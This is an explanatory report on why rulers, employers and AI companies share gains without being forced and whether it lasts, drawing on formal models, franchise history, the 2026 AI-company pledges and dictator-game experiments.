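# When powerful actors share gains without being forced, and whether it lasts

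## What counts as sharing without being forced

People and institutions that control large gains sometimes share part of them with others who cannot force them to. Roman emperors handed out grain, some factory owners paid pensions before any law required it, rich families endowed hospitals, and Alaska sends its residents a yearly cheque from its oil fund. Economists, political scientists and historians disagree about why this happens and whether it tends to last.

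AI has made the disagreement practical. In 2026 the developers Anthropic and OpenAI both promised the public part of what they expect to earn, Anthropic through a fund that is to hold 5% of its shares and OpenAI mainly through the nonprofit foundation that controls it. In October, Pollard and Grantham-Philips reported in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (2026) that the companies had not yet settled how the sharing would work, how open they would be about it, or who would choose the beneficiaries. Nobody can yet make them pay more than the taxes any company owes. Senator Bernie Sanders published a bill in June 2026 that would take half the stock of the leading AI companies for a public fund, but it is unlikely to pass under a Republican Congress, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). For now, a public share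 in the gains from AI depends largely on the companies' willingness to give one.

### A scale of force

Unforced sharing means giving up gains when no law, revolt, strike or lost vote would have taken them at that moment. The words "at that moment" do a lot of work here, because a giver who is safe today may still be buying off a danger that is ten years away. Being forced is a matter of degree, and it is convenient to cut the range into four steps:

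- Open compulsion: somebody with the power to do so orders the sharing. Teele (2020), in *Women & the Vote*, finds that in 28% of the countries where women have the vote, a conqueror or colonial power imposed it.
- Visible threat: the giver still decides, but can see the people who will take more if the answer is no. The poorer classes mostly won the vote this way, according to Przeworski (2009), in *Conquered or Granted?*, a statistical study of voting rights across the world.
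- Distant threat: nobody can take the gains now, though the giver has grounds to fear that somebody will later, as Otto von Bismarck had when the German state began insuring workers in the 1880s, with a socialist party growing but far from power.
- No threat: refusing would cost the giver nothing, now or later. A student in a laboratory who splits ten dollars with a stranger, under rules that keep both of them anonymous, comes about as close to this as anyone does.

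Where a case falls on the scale depends on what the giver stood to lose by refusing and how likely that loss was. Suppose a company hands over 5% of its shares while a bill to take 50% is before the legislature. If the gift lowers the chance of the levy by ten percentage points, the owners break even (0.10 × 50% = 5%), and fear alone is enough to explain the gift. If it lowers the chance by only one point, it saves them an expected 0.5%, and something other than fear of the levy has to account for the remaining 4.5%. In a real case nobody, including the owners, knows how much the gift changes the odds. But the example shows that a gift can look generous, be made under no immediate threat, and still be sensible as insurance.

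The AI promises probably belong near the "distant threat" category. Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026) reports that American billionaires, including the heads of AI companies, were proposing their own remedies for inequality in the spring of 2026 because they were anxious to defuse a populist revolt. This is one outlet's interpretation of their motives. The pressure itself is easier to document, and it comes from the right as well as the left. In the same month that Sanders published the bill, Roll Call noted, President Trump told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public".

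The scale doesn't specify who applies the force or when to assess a case. The force need not come from the recipients. Women in a country whose conqueror imposed female suffrage did not compel anybody themselves, and if the conqueror left, they might have had little besides their votes to protect that right. Timing matters because a benefit can begin as a free gift and later become law, which openly compels the giver to continue. Each case therefore needs to be placed on the scale at least twice, at the start and some years later, or a researcher will credit to goodwill what the courts were enforcing.

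Sharing also requires the giver to give something up. Anthropic's fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, and the accounting professor Brian Mittendorf told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that the announcement was "more of an intention to do things in the future" than a present act. A pledge like this is evidence about willingness to share, but it becomes sharing only when the money or shares reach someone else.

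### Four explanations

Explanations in the literature for why powerful actors share without being forced fit fairly well into four groups. The threat explanation is that they share to head off revolt, electoral defeat, unions or regulation. The investment explanation is that they share because healthier, better taught or more settled people produce more for them, pay them more or fight harder for them. The loyalty explanation is that they share to win the support, or at least the acquiescence, of people whose backing they need to keep their position. The conviction explanation is that they share out of belief, duty, sympathy or a wish to be honoured.

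Threat and loyalty are easy to confuse because both involve a giver who wants to stay powerful. Under the threat explanation, the giver shares so that recipients who could hurt them choose not to, while under the loyalty explanation, the giver shares in exchange for something the recipients have, usually votes or obedience. According to *Conquered or Granted?*, the vote was extended to poorer men in response to threats of revolution, whereas its extension to women seems to have followed electoral calculation. Teele similarly concludes that in the 44% of countries where women got the vote gradually, after some of the men, politicians supported reform when they faced real competition and believed that women would, on average, vote for their party.

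Motives are usually mixed, sometimes within one person. The British Reform Act of 1832, which widened the electorate, is an example. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson 2000) treats the nineteenth-century reforms in the West as strategic decisions by elites to prevent unrest and revolution. *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (Lizzeri and Persico 2004) looks at the same British reform and finds politicians who wanted to cut back patronage and make government serve the public, which is closer to the investment explanation. It names Lord Grey, the prime minister who carried the Act, as one of them. But Grey had also told Parliament that the principle of the reform was to prevent the necessity of revolution, so both readings may well be right about him.

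The four reasons are still worth distinguishing because each stops applying under different conditions. Actors who share out of fear stop when the threat goes away. Those who share as an investment stop when they no longer need anything the recipients produce, and those who share to buy loyalty stop when someone else's loyalty matters more. Those who share out of conviction may continue through all of these changes, but they can die, sell up or change their minds.

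### What it means for sharing to last

Persistence means that provision continues, in real value and coverage, after the original giver or the original reason for giving is gone. There are three ways to measure it, and they can give different results.

The simplest measure of whether sharing lasts is the number of years it has survived. A scheme still running has an unknown lifespan, so its age is only a lower bound, and a scheme that began last year provides almost no evidence. The start date also matters, and it would be odd to count from an announcement when the payments have barely begun. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) reproduces a New York Times report that the OpenAI Foundation held about $167 billion in OpenAI equity and share rights at the end of 2025 and had awarded about $41 million in grants that year. The foundation had started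 the year with about $14 million on hand, before the company's restructuring, so the small payout is weak evidence about its intentions.

The next measure is real value per recipient, meaning what the benefit buys after inflation. A pension fixed at $1,000 a year loses about 45% of its purchasing power over twenty years if prices rise by 3% a year. The giver never has to announce a cut, and counting only the years of payment would miss the loss. But a giver who tightens the rules and drops half the recipients can keep the value per recipient constant, or even raise it, so the number of recipients has to be reported alongside the amount.

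The hardest test of sharing is whether it survives a change of giver, such as a new ruler, a new owner or the founder's heirs. When Unilever, the consumer goods company, bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that an independent board would look after the brand's social mission. The arrangement held for years while the two sides could tolerate each other, but it eventually broke down. Fortune (2026) reports that Unilever fired the brand's chief executive after a battle over political issues, the co-founder Jerry Greenfield quit, and Unilever spun off its ice cream businesses. The board had enough power to cost Unilever money, and Unilever responded by getting rid of the business.

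The three measures share a problem that is central to Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, which is that transfers now do not ensure transfers later. A giver who is free to share is generally free to stop, and recipients know it. In their account, this is why elites under threat of revolution extended the vote instead of just handing out money, since the vote changed who would decide about the money in future.

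### Two traps in the evidence

Well-known cases are a poor sample because people remember schemes that lasted a very long time or failed publicly, while those that lapsed in a bad year leave little or no record. If a hundred employers each chose to start a pension scheme, ten schemes might run for fifty years, ten might collapse in scandal, and eighty might fade out without anyone outside the firm noticing. A historian working from books and newspapers would find only the ten that lasted and the ten that collapsed, and might conclude that half of the schemes had lasted, when only one in ten had.

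Sceptics can rely on selected examples as easily as optimists can. An opinion piece in Arab News argues from history that people whose wealth and ownership are locked in "rarely volunteer to dilute themselves", and compares asking AI owners to share with asking Victorian mill owners to invent the welfare state. The comparison is fair as far as it goes, but an optimist can reply that Titus Salt, a Victorian mill owner, built his workforce a village with houses and a school. Neither example shows how often owners share voluntarily, so testing the "rarely" claim requires counting cases.

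*Democracy by Mistake* (Treisman 2020) examines every democratization since 1800 to see how many fit theories in which rulers choose to share or surrender power. In those theories, rulers do so to prevent revolution, motivate citizens to fight in wars, get governments to provide public goods, outbid rivals within the elite, or limit violence between factions. Conviction is not among these motives. These motives may help explain up to about a third of the cases. In more than two-thirds, the evidence suggests that the rulers were trying to prevent democracy and made mistakes that weakened their hold on power. The proportions may be different when people share money, but some of what later looks like a gift may still have been a mistake, and none of this report's four explanations fits a giver who never meant to share.

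The other mistake is to take givers at their word. Companies and donors have an obvious reason to talk about duty. Politicians often need the votes of colleagues who distrust idealism, so they may present a reform they believe in as self-interest. Grey was addressing people with a great deal to lose from a revolution, and would have had reason to mention one whatever his private motive. Przeworski draws partly on explicit statements by the people involved, which are weak support for the threat explanation by themselves. The statistical results also support that explanation, and they do not depend on anyone's candour.

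In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a long essay that gave both moral and self-interested reasons for sharing wealth. It said that wealthy people have an obligation to help society cope with AI's economic effects. It also offered billionaires a "pragmatic argument" for supporting a well-made tax, which was that they would otherwise get "a bad version designed by a mob". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, thought the essay also worked as marketing for Anthropic, but added that this did not make Amodei insincere. Conviction, threat and commercial advantage all pointed in the same direction, and readers cannot tell from the text which of them would have been enough without the others. Critics cannot tell either. The AI researcher Gary Marcus was also guessing at motive when he wrote that Anthropic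 was trying to "curry public favor" with its fund, although anybody can check the complaint that the company kept control.

Conduct is the better guide, but the timing of a gift is often ambiguous. Anthropic announced its fund while preparing a record share sale and "in the face of increasingly negative public reactions" to AI (Rao 2026, *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*), which looks like a response to pressure. But a share sale also makes a company's stock easy to turn into cash for good causes, so a sincere giver might have picked the same month. What givers do after the original reason fades is more telling, because someone who shared out of fear can be expected to cut back, unlike someone who shared out of conviction. In each case, the relevant evidence is whether the giver cut back, how much pressure the giver was under, and what the giver got in return.

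Different kinds of evidence can answer different parts of this question. A formal model can show which motives would lead a self-interested giver to share and under what conditions the sharing would stop, but not whether those conditions ever held. Experiments can remove the threat completely, which history almost never does, but they use small stakes and ordinary people instead of powerful ones. Statistical studies can test whether sharing follows pressure across many countries, including the forgotten ones, but researchers have to infer motives from proxies such as strikes and riots. Company records give dates, costs and the names of people the employer dropped, but only for firms that kept their papers. Case histories can follow a single decision closely enough to show that a giver said one thing in public and another in private, but they suffer most from the selection problem. Researchers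 can read the AI companies' promises for their terms, such as who controls the shares and who may withdraw them, but most of the promises are less than a year old, so they can't yet show whether the sharing lasts.

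## What formal models say about why the powerful share

A formal model describes imaginary people, what each wants and what each can do. The modeler then works out how they would behave if they all acted sensibly. In most models of sharing, the giver is selfish. Economists assume this partly for convenience and partly to test whether sharing can be explained without generosity. The assumption leaves out the explanation that the powerful share out of conviction, which has to be added separately.

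### Threat: handouts that nobody trusts

Acemoglu and Robinson built the best-known model of sharing under threat to explain why nineteenth-century elites gave poorer men the vote. They and Simon Johnson won the 2024 Nobel economics prize. In its account of the award, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) lists the model among the papers that help explain why only some societies adopt institutions that promote growth.

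The model has two players, a rich elite that sets the taxes and a poor majority without the vote. Each year runs as follows:

1. Chance decides whether revolt is worthwhile. In most years it would destroy everything there is to seize. In a few, perhaps after a lost war or in a slump, it would destroy only part.
2. The elite either extends the vote or keeps power and chooses how much to tax and hand out.
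3. The poor decide whether to revolt. If they do, they win and the elite loses everything.

The poor know that the elite's payments will stop when the threat of revolt passes, so if such threats are rare, even the largest possible payments may be worth less to them than a revolt. The elite then has to extend the vote, which it cannot take back.

A numerical example makes the commitment problem easier to see. Suppose the elite has an income of 100 a year and a revolt would give the public 30 a year forever. The public values a payment next year at 0.9 of the same payment today (its discount factor), so revolt is worth 30 / (1 − 0.9) = 300. Revolt is possible in any given year with probability q, and the elite offers a handout of T whenever it is. In a year when revolt is possible, the offer is worth T today plus 0.9qT from next year, 0.81qT from the year after and so on, which adds up to T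 × (1 + 9q).

- If threats come in one year of ten, the offer is worth 1.9T. The elite cannot hand over more than its whole income, so the offer is worth at most 190. Handouts cannot prevent revolt, and the elite needs a binding device.
- If threats come in half of all years, the offer is worth 5.5T, and a T of about 55 is enough.
- If no threat is ever possible, the elite gives nothing.

The dividing line is q = 2/9, or a little more than one year in five. It rises with the gains from revolt. If revolt would bring 40 a year instead of 30, handouts work only when threats come at least one year in three. Acemoglu and Robinson likewise find that a more unequal society is harder to calm with temporary payments.

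People who can threaten the powerful often get only money, because the frequent threat makes the promise of future handouts believable. Those who can rarely threaten have little reason to believe such a promise, so they get the vote instead. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had by far the largest left-wing party in Europe, built a welfare state long before it became a democracy, while Britain and France extended the vote.

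In the example, the vote is an expensive way for the elite to commit to sharing, since voters who can take 30 a year can probably take more. The elite would rather, if it could, set up a trust that paid out exactly 30 a year and that neither side could change. Social security programmes may be a weaker version of such a trust. They seem harder to cut than other transfers, and Acemoglu and Robinson ask whether governments set some of them up partly for that reason.

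They also use timing to argue against the conviction explanation. Educated Europeans had been reading Rousseau and Paine since the early nineteenth century, so new ideas do not easily explain why the elites of Sweden and Germany gave way so much later than those of Britain and France. They make an exception for votes for women in Britain, which they attribute mostly to changed values because these votes moved little money from rich to poor. If they are right, conviction led elites to share power when doing so cost them little money.

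The threat of revolt is open to doubt. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson 1993) points out that each person who joins a revolt bears the full risk and gets a tiny share of the benefit, so people will usually stay at home however much they would all gain. It adds that resolute autocrats have survived while inflicting terrible suffering. Acemoglu and Robinson answer that rebels can exclude anyone who stayed at home from the spoils. That is plausible for land and jobs, but less so for lower taxes or a free press, which reach everybody. Acemoglu and Robinson also set aside the possibility that people stay at home because each expects the others to.

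In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, nobody can withdraw the vote. They defend this assumption by arguing that excluding people becomes difficult once political parties have formed. But their own historical account includes France, which gave all men the vote after the revolution of 1848, then took it from 2.8 million of them in 1850, when nobody could defend it any longer. The elite in the model also can't give people the vote a few at a time. Buchheim and Ulbricht's version allows reforms of any size, and a revolt in it can lead to anything from one-person rule to full democracy.

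Acemoglu and Robinson have corrected their paper's proposition on the choice between handouts and the vote, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) comments on that correction. The calculations above only value the handouts, so they do not depend on the proposition. Osborne (2024), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, argues that Acemoglu and Robinson misread Earl Grey's remarks about preventing revolution. If he is right, the remarks are poor evidence that fear of revolution drove the British reform of 1832, and that claim has to rest on the unrest that came before it.

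### How a promise can hold without a court

The poor in this model consider only who holds power now and whether revolt is currently possible, so they never reward or punish past conduct. In an appendix, Acemoglu and Robinson drop that restriction and find that the elite can avoid extending the vote even when threats of revolt are much rarer.

Handouts failed in the earlier case, where threats come in one year of ten. If the elite instead promises 30 every year, safe or dangerous, the promise is worth exactly the 300 that revolt would bring. The public does not revolt as long as the elite keeps paying. If the elite misses one payment, the public stops believing promises about safe years and revolts at the next opportunity.

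An elite that keeps its promise has 70 a year forever, worth 700. An elite that breaks it in a safe year keeps the full 100 a year until the next threat and then loses everything, which is worth 100 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or about 526. So the elite keeps its promise, though no court compels it. The public's threat to revolt is credible because after a breach it can expect handouts only in threat years, worth at most 190, and revolt is the better choice.

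Game theorists call such a promise self-enforcing. It holds as long as cheating saves the giver less today than it costs the giver later. In a safe year the elite would save 30 by cheating and lose about 204 in future income (in today's terms), so there is a fair amount of slack. Several kinds of shock can use it up:

- The threat fades. Once revolt becomes possible less often than about once in 21 years, the elite does better by cheating.
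- The giver's horizon shortens. The promise fails if the elite comes to value next year at less than about 0.81 of this year, as an ageing ruler without an heir might, or an owner about to sell.
- The giver has a windfall. Suppose the promise is for 30% of income and income jumps to 700 for a single year. The payment due is 210, more than the 204 that cheating would cost. A permanent rise in everyone's stakes would not have this effect, because it makes the future more valuable along with the temptation.
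- The giver finds a soft landing. If the elite could answer the next threat by granting a vote that cost it only 30 a year, it would pay nothing until then and be better off. In Acemoglu and Robinson's appendix the vote is punishment enough only because the new voters tax as heavily as they can.

A firm that drops its pension promise in the year it closes has much the same incentives as an elite with a short horizon, since the workers cannot punish it by refusing to deal with it later. Recipients also have to notice a breach before they can punish it, which is easy when a payment is missed but hard when inflation slowly erodes what they receive.

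Repeated dealing makes the promise possible but doesn't guarantee it. If the public expects to be cheated in safe years whatever has happened before, the elite gains nothing by paying in those years, and both sides return to handouts that the public doesn't trust. Repetition also doesn't help where the public can never punish the elite.

### Investment: sharing that pays for itself

In Olson's own theory, a ruler can gain by sharing even without a revolt. Roving bandits take all they can find and move on, so people in their path produce very little. A bandit who settles down, drives off his rivals and takes a regular share gets more in the long run, because people plant more when they can keep part of the harvest. Olson got the idea from reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s. Feng taxed heavily but suppressed other bandits, and most people in his territory seem to have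 preferred him to them.

This "stationary bandit" will also pay for order, roads and anything else that raises what he can tax. If he takes one-third of national income, he gets back one-third of whatever a road adds to it, so he builds the road only if it adds at least three times its cost. He also sets taxes at whatever rate brings in the most revenue. A ruling majority sets a lower rate because it earns wages and profits as well as collecting taxes, so it loses both market income and tax revenue when the economy shrinks. McGuire and Olson (1996) later proved in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* that such a majority always redistributes less than an autocrat, and nothing if it earns a large enough share of market income.

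The arrangement depends on the ruler expecting to stay in power. Take a mill worth 100 that yields 10 a year in tax. Ignoring discounting, a ruler who expects to last thirty years gains more by taxing it, while one who expects to be gone in five gains more by seizing it. Olson remarks that subjects therefore have good reason to mean it when they shout "long live the king". A ruler can promise not to seize the mill, but no judge can hold an autocrat to it, so Olson concludes that such promises are never completely credible.

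*Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects that real dictators are not this businesslike, citing Stalin and Mao. Olson can partly answer this, since his ruler may want revenue for armies and prestige as much as for palaces, and all of these need a productive population. But his theory does not cover a ruler who will wreck the harvest to destroy a class of enemies.

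*Das Human-Kapital* (Galor and Moav, 2006) applies similar reasoning to factory owners and schools. They argue that machines are more profitable when skilled people run them. Each extra year of schooling adds less to a person's skill than the year before, so an economy gains more from spreading schooling widely than from concentrating it on a few people. Poor families cannot borrow to pay for school, so without public money too few children go. A single employer has little reason to pay for schools. James Kitson, a Leeds iron-master, told a parliamentary committee in 1867–68 that manufacturers who founded schools would be doing it "in order that others may reap the benefit". So owners asked the state to provide schools for everyone, and were willing to pay much of the cost.

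The theory fits the timing in England fairly well. In 1841 fewer than 5% of male workers had jobs that strictly required reading, and the state had spent very little on teaching them. Employers became keener on educating workers as industry needed more skill, and more so after the Paris Exhibition of 1867, where Britain dominated only 10 of the 90 classes of manufactures. Landowners, by contrast, gained less from educated workers and wanted labourers to stay put. Galor, Moav and Vollrath argue in *Inequality and Growth* that landowners favoured policies that kept the masses from schooling.

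Acemoglu and Robinson argue instead that mass schooling followed the extension of the vote, and England's Education Act of 1870 did come three years after a large expansion of the franchise. Galor and Moav reply that members of Parliament from counties with skill-intensive industry were more likely to support the 1902 education reform. Fear of revolution doesn't easily explain this difference, since members from other counties presumably shared that fear.

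Lizzeri and Persico ask whether an elite with nothing to fear would ever share power. In their example, a town has 100 people with £1 each, and only 50 of them, the elite, can vote. The government can take everyone's £1 and either spend the £100 on a sewer worth £3 to each inhabitant or give the money to chosen voters. One party promises the sewer. Its rival promises slightly more than £3 in cash to 33 voters and nothing to anybody else. The rival wins with 33 of the 50 votes, so the town gets no sewer, and the other 17 members of the elite lose their money and get nothing back.

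If all 100 inhabitants can vote, £100 still buys only 33 votes at that price, which is too few to win. Both parties therefore promise the sewer, and all 50 members of the elite get something worth £3. Any of them who had been unsure of being among the 33 to be bribed would have voted for the reform. The result holds when the sewer is worth between £2 and £4 a head. Below £2, bribery still wins after the reform, and above £4, bribery fails even without the reform.

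Lizzeri and Persico prove that, in their model, every member of the elite opposes extending the vote if there is no valuable public good to provide, because new voters only mean more people sharing the same money. They argue that conditions in British cities created the need for public goods. Life expectancy in the large provincial cities had fallen to 29 years in the 1830s, and cholera killed 32,000 people in 1831–32 and spread beyond the poor districts.

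One objection is that many of the people concerned expected to lose. Acemoglu and Robinson quote Lord Elcho, an opponent of reform in the 1860s, who thought democracy meant "enabling the poor to tax the rich". By Lizzeri and Persico's figures, Elcho was largely wrong for several decades. Spending on poor relief fell after 1832, and taxes took a smaller share of national income in 1900 than in 1800, when Britain was at war. The share of public spending that went through local government, which built the drains and waterworks, rose from 17% in 1790 to 41% in 1890. These figures show that reform could benefit much of the elite, but not that the elite voted for it for that reason. Lizzeri and Persico accept that a latent threat of violence helped bring about reform, and offer their model as an addition to that explanation.

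### Loyalty: how many supporters a ruler needs

A ruler who faces no threat of a popular uprising can still lose power to a rival. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002), in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, define two groups around a leader. The selectorate is everyone with some say in choosing the leader, which means the voters in a democracy and perhaps the senior officers in a military regime. The winning coalition is the smallest number of them whose support keeps the leader in place. A leader can reward supporters with private goods, such as monopolies and bribes, or with public goods that benefit the whole society, such as security and the rule of law.

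A leader can keep supporters happy with private rewards or public goods, and which is cheaper depends on how many supporters the leader needs. Suppose a leader has $1,000, which could pay for a public good worth $20 to everybody. If the leader needs 10 supporters, each could get $100 in private rewards and would prefer that. If the leader needs 100, each could get only $10 and would prefer the public good. The two options are worth the same to each supporter when the leader needs 50. A selfish leader who needs more than 50 provides the public good because it is the cheapest way to keep them happy, and everyone else in the country benefits too.

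For a coalition of a given size, a larger selectorate lets the leader pay supporters less and keep more. A rival can promise a place in the coalition to anyone who defects, but may prefer other people once in power, so a defector's chance of keeping a place is the size of the coalition divided by the size of the selectorate. With a coalition of 10, the same $1,000, no public goods and a discount factor of 0.9, a rival can offer each defector at most $100 in the first year. If the selectorate has 1,000 members, the defector has a 1% chance of being paid after that, and the leader can keep supporters loyal for about $10 each. If the selectorate has only 20 members, the chance is 50% and the leader must pay each supporter about $18.

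The same logic suggests that provision will gradually decline even without a dramatic event. *Political Life Cycles* (Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, January 2026) adds that leaders learn only slowly which supporters they like and trust. A new leader's supporters may soon be replaced, so the leader has to give them more to keep them loyal. Those who survive several reshuffles can expect to stay, have more to lose from a change of leader, and will help suppress a rebellion, so the leader can give everyone less. In the paper's data, total benefits, public goods and freedoms all decline the longer a leader is in power, while the proportion going to private rewards rises. The effect is small compared with the differences between political systems, but it appears without any change of ruler, law or stated policy.

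In *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith model leaders who can respond to unrest either by providing more public goods or by restricting freedoms people need to organize a revolt, such as free assembly. The elite in the earlier example lacked the second option. Which response leaders choose depends partly on where the government gets its revenue.

The main objection to the selectorate model is statistical. Clarke and Stone (2008) argue in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* that the original tests suffer from omitted variable bias, so the apparent effect of coalition size may be due to something the tests left out. Melnick and colleagues cite other studies finding that more democratic governments spend proportionately more on public goods. This supports the model's prediction, but democracies have a free press and courts as well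 as large coalitions, so the finding does not show which of these causes the higher spending.

### Conviction: a giver who cares a little

To add conviction as a motive in the example, suppose revolt is impossible, the public has its own income of 10 a year, and an extra unit of money is worth a tenth as much to somebody ten times as rich. The elite cares about the public's wellbeing, but gives it one-hundredth of the weight it gives its own.

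Such an elite gives only when it is more than 100 times as rich as the public, and it gives until it is exactly 100 times as rich. If the public's income is 10, an elite with an income of 100 gives nothing. An elite with an income of 10,000 gives about 89, which is less than 1% of its income but raises the public's income almost tenfold. In general, if the weight on others is a, the giver's income Y and the public's y, the gift is (aY − y) / (1 + a) whenever that is above zero. The elite therefore gives only if a is greater than y/Y, a threshold that approaches zero as the giver gets richer.

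So a very rich giver needs very little goodwill to give something. But however rich this elite becomes, it never gives as much as 1% of its income, whereas the public in the earlier example could extract 30%. The giving can also end when an heir cares less. If the elite with 10,000 has an heir whose concern is one two-thousandth, the heir gives nothing.

How much an elite gives depends heavily on whether its concern adds up across people. If 1,000 people each live on 10, an elite with 10,000 that cares about each of them one-hundredth as much as it cares about itself would give away about 82% of its money. Few rich people give away that much, which suggests that people's concern for a crowd is much less than their concern for one person multiplied by the number of people in it.

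The result also depends on the giver running out of better things to buy, which Olson gives a reason to doubt. He observes that the heavy burden autocrats impose comes less from their palaces than from their appetite for military power, prestige and larger territories, which has no natural limit. A giver who values the ten-thousandth unit as much as the first, and assumes everyone else does too, gives nothing unless he cares more about other people than about himself. The desire for prestige may instead encourage giving, since a public gift is one way to gain it.

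### When the reason disappears

The models differ most in what they predict once the original cause is gone.

| Explanation and model | What happens when the cause disappears | Main objection | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat (Acemoglu and Robinson) | Handouts stop in the first safe year. A self-enforcing promise survives quiet years but fails once threats become too rare. The vote stays unless someone can repeal it. | People leave revolt to others, so the threat is weak. | Rebels can deny the spoils to those who stay at home. |
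| Investment (Olson) | A ruler who expects to leave soon stops building and starts seizing. | Real dictators do not maximize revenue. | Armies and prestige need revenue too. |
| Investment (Galor and Moav) | Owners stop backing schools when skilled workers no longer raise profits. | Schools followed the vote. | Support in 1902 followed local industry's need for skill. |
| Investment (Lizzeri and Persico) | The elite opposes any further extension when public goods lose their value. Existing voters can defend what they have. | Many in the elite expected to lose. | For decades redistribution stayed low and public works grew. |
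| Loyalty (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues) | Benefits shrink as the leader grows secure, and go to a narrower group if the leader needs fewer supporters. | Coalition size may stand in for other parts of democracy. | Democracies do spend more on public goods, though this does not isolate the cause. |
| Conviction (the caring giver) | Giving continues without any threat or return, until the giver dies, sells up or cares less. | The rich may never run out of other wants. | Honour is one of those wants, and gifts can buy it. |

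## Experiments on people who control how money is divided

Economists test for unforced sharing with the dictator game. An experimenter gives one person, the dictator, a sum such as $10, and the dictator decides how much of it, if any, to pass to a stranger who has no say. The two usually play once and never learn each other's names, so a dictator who cares only about money keeps everything.

In a dictator game, one player, the "dictator", decides alone how to divide a sum of money with another. Engel (2011), in *Dictator games*, pooled more than a hundred experiments and found that dictators gave away about 28% of the money on average. About 36% of dictators gave nothing, so those who gave something gave more than 40% on average.

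In the related ultimatum game, the other person can refuse the split, and then neither gets anything. Oosterbeek and colleagues found in a 2004 meta-analysis that people offer about 40% on average. Taking away the power to refuse lowers the average to 28%, though this comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of experiments. It suggests that most of what people offer in the laboratory doesn't depend on fear of the other player.

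Later experiments make this evidence for the conviction explanation look weaker than it does at first. They kept the dictator's power the same and changed details that shouldn't matter to someone who simply wants a stranger to have more money.

### When dictators can also take

In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, List (2007) gave both students in each pair $5 and gave one of them, the dictator, another $5. In the ordinary version, dictators could pass on any part of the extra $5. In other versions they could also take money from their partner, either $1 or as much as $5. In the last version, both students had worked for their money.

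| Version | Dictators | Share who gave | Median transfer | Mean transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give only | 24 | 71% | $1.00 | $1.33 |
| Give, or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0 | $0.33 |
| Give, or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$4.50 | −$2.48 |
| Give, or take up to $5, with earned money | 47 | 6% | $0 | −$1.00 |

Giving dictators the option to take money removed nearly all the giving. The option should make no difference to a dictator who wants to give $1, because they can still give it.

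In the caring-giver model, givers stop sharing when the ratio of the other person's money to their own equals the weight they place on that person. Counting only the money in the experiment, the median dictator in the ordinary version ended with $9 and left the partner with $6, which implies a weight of about two-thirds. The median dictator who could take up to $5 ended with $14.50 and left the partner 50 cents, which implies a weight of about one-thirtieth. Students from the same university are very unlikely to have differed that much in how they felt about strangers, so the model must be missing something.

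List suggests that people infer from the situation what is expected of them. In the usual game, an authority figure has just handed the dictator some money and asks whether they would like to share it, so giving nothing is the meanest option. When the dictator can also take money, giving nothing looks fairly decent. List calls this interpretation speculative, and it doesn't imply that the dictators are purely selfish. Even when they could take up to $5, they took about half of that on average.

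Bardsley had already found a similar effect in a game where dictators could give up to seven units or take up to two. Engel reported in a meta-analysis that the option to take had no significant effect, but Zhang and Ortmann reanalysed the data in 2014 and found that it clearly reduced giving. Their reanalysis supported Engel's other results.

Powerful people outside the laboratory can usually take as well as give. A ruler can raise taxes, and an employer can cut wages. The ordinary dictator game only lets players give, so it probably overstates how much powerful people would hand over. It may also miss cases where they could take more but choose not to, a restraint that matters more to the recipients than gifts do.

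### Earned money

The last row of List's table covers a version in which both students in each pair worked for their money. They spent half an hour sorting mail for a charity, and List paid the dictators $10 and their partners $5 for the same task. Hardly any dictators gave, but only 13 of the 47 took anything. Two-thirds left the amounts as they were, although there was no obvious reason for one student to earn twice as much as the other. The belief that people should keep what they earn stopped most dictators from taking their partners' money, but it also gave them a reason not to share their own.

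Hoffman, McCabe and Smith designed a version in which even the experimenter could not tell what each dictator had done, and about 40% of dictators still shared. Cherry, Shogren and Frykblom (2002) got the most extreme result, in *Hardnose the Dictator*, by combining this secrecy with money the dictators had earned. When the sums were also large by the standards of such experiments, 97% kept everything, according to Buchanan (2017) in *Smile, Dictator, You're on Camera*.

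The lecture notes *Ultimatum & Dictator Games* give separate figures for the two changes, apparently from the same experiment. When dictators were granted the money, 17% gave nothing. The share rose to 80% when they had earned the money by answering test questions, and to 96% when their choices were also secret. If these figures are right, earning the money had a much larger effect than secrecy.

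How much people share may therefore depend heavily on whether they see the gains as earned. A government that finds oil under its territory is roughly like a dictator who was handed $10. A founder who spent fifteen years building a company is more like the dictator who answered the test questions, even if the company's success owed a lot to luck.

### Excuses and audiences

In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Kuang, Dana and Weber gave dictators a way to avoid finding out how their choice would affect the other player. Option A paid the dictator $6 and the other player $1, while option B paid them $5 each. When dictators could see all four payoffs, 74% chose B, giving up $1 so that the other player could have $4 more.

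In the other version, a coin toss decided whether to swap the other player's payments. Option A still paid the dictator $6, but it now gave the other player either $1 or $5. Dictators could click a button to find out which, at no cost. About half of them didn't click. In the pairs whose interests conflicted, every dictator who didn't click chose A, and only 37% of all dictators chose B.

The selfish step here is declining to look, because a dictator who cared about the other player would have clicked to see the result of the toss. A dictator who doesn't know the result can't help the other player by choosing B, since each option is equally likely to pay the other player $5, so choosing A is then reasonable.

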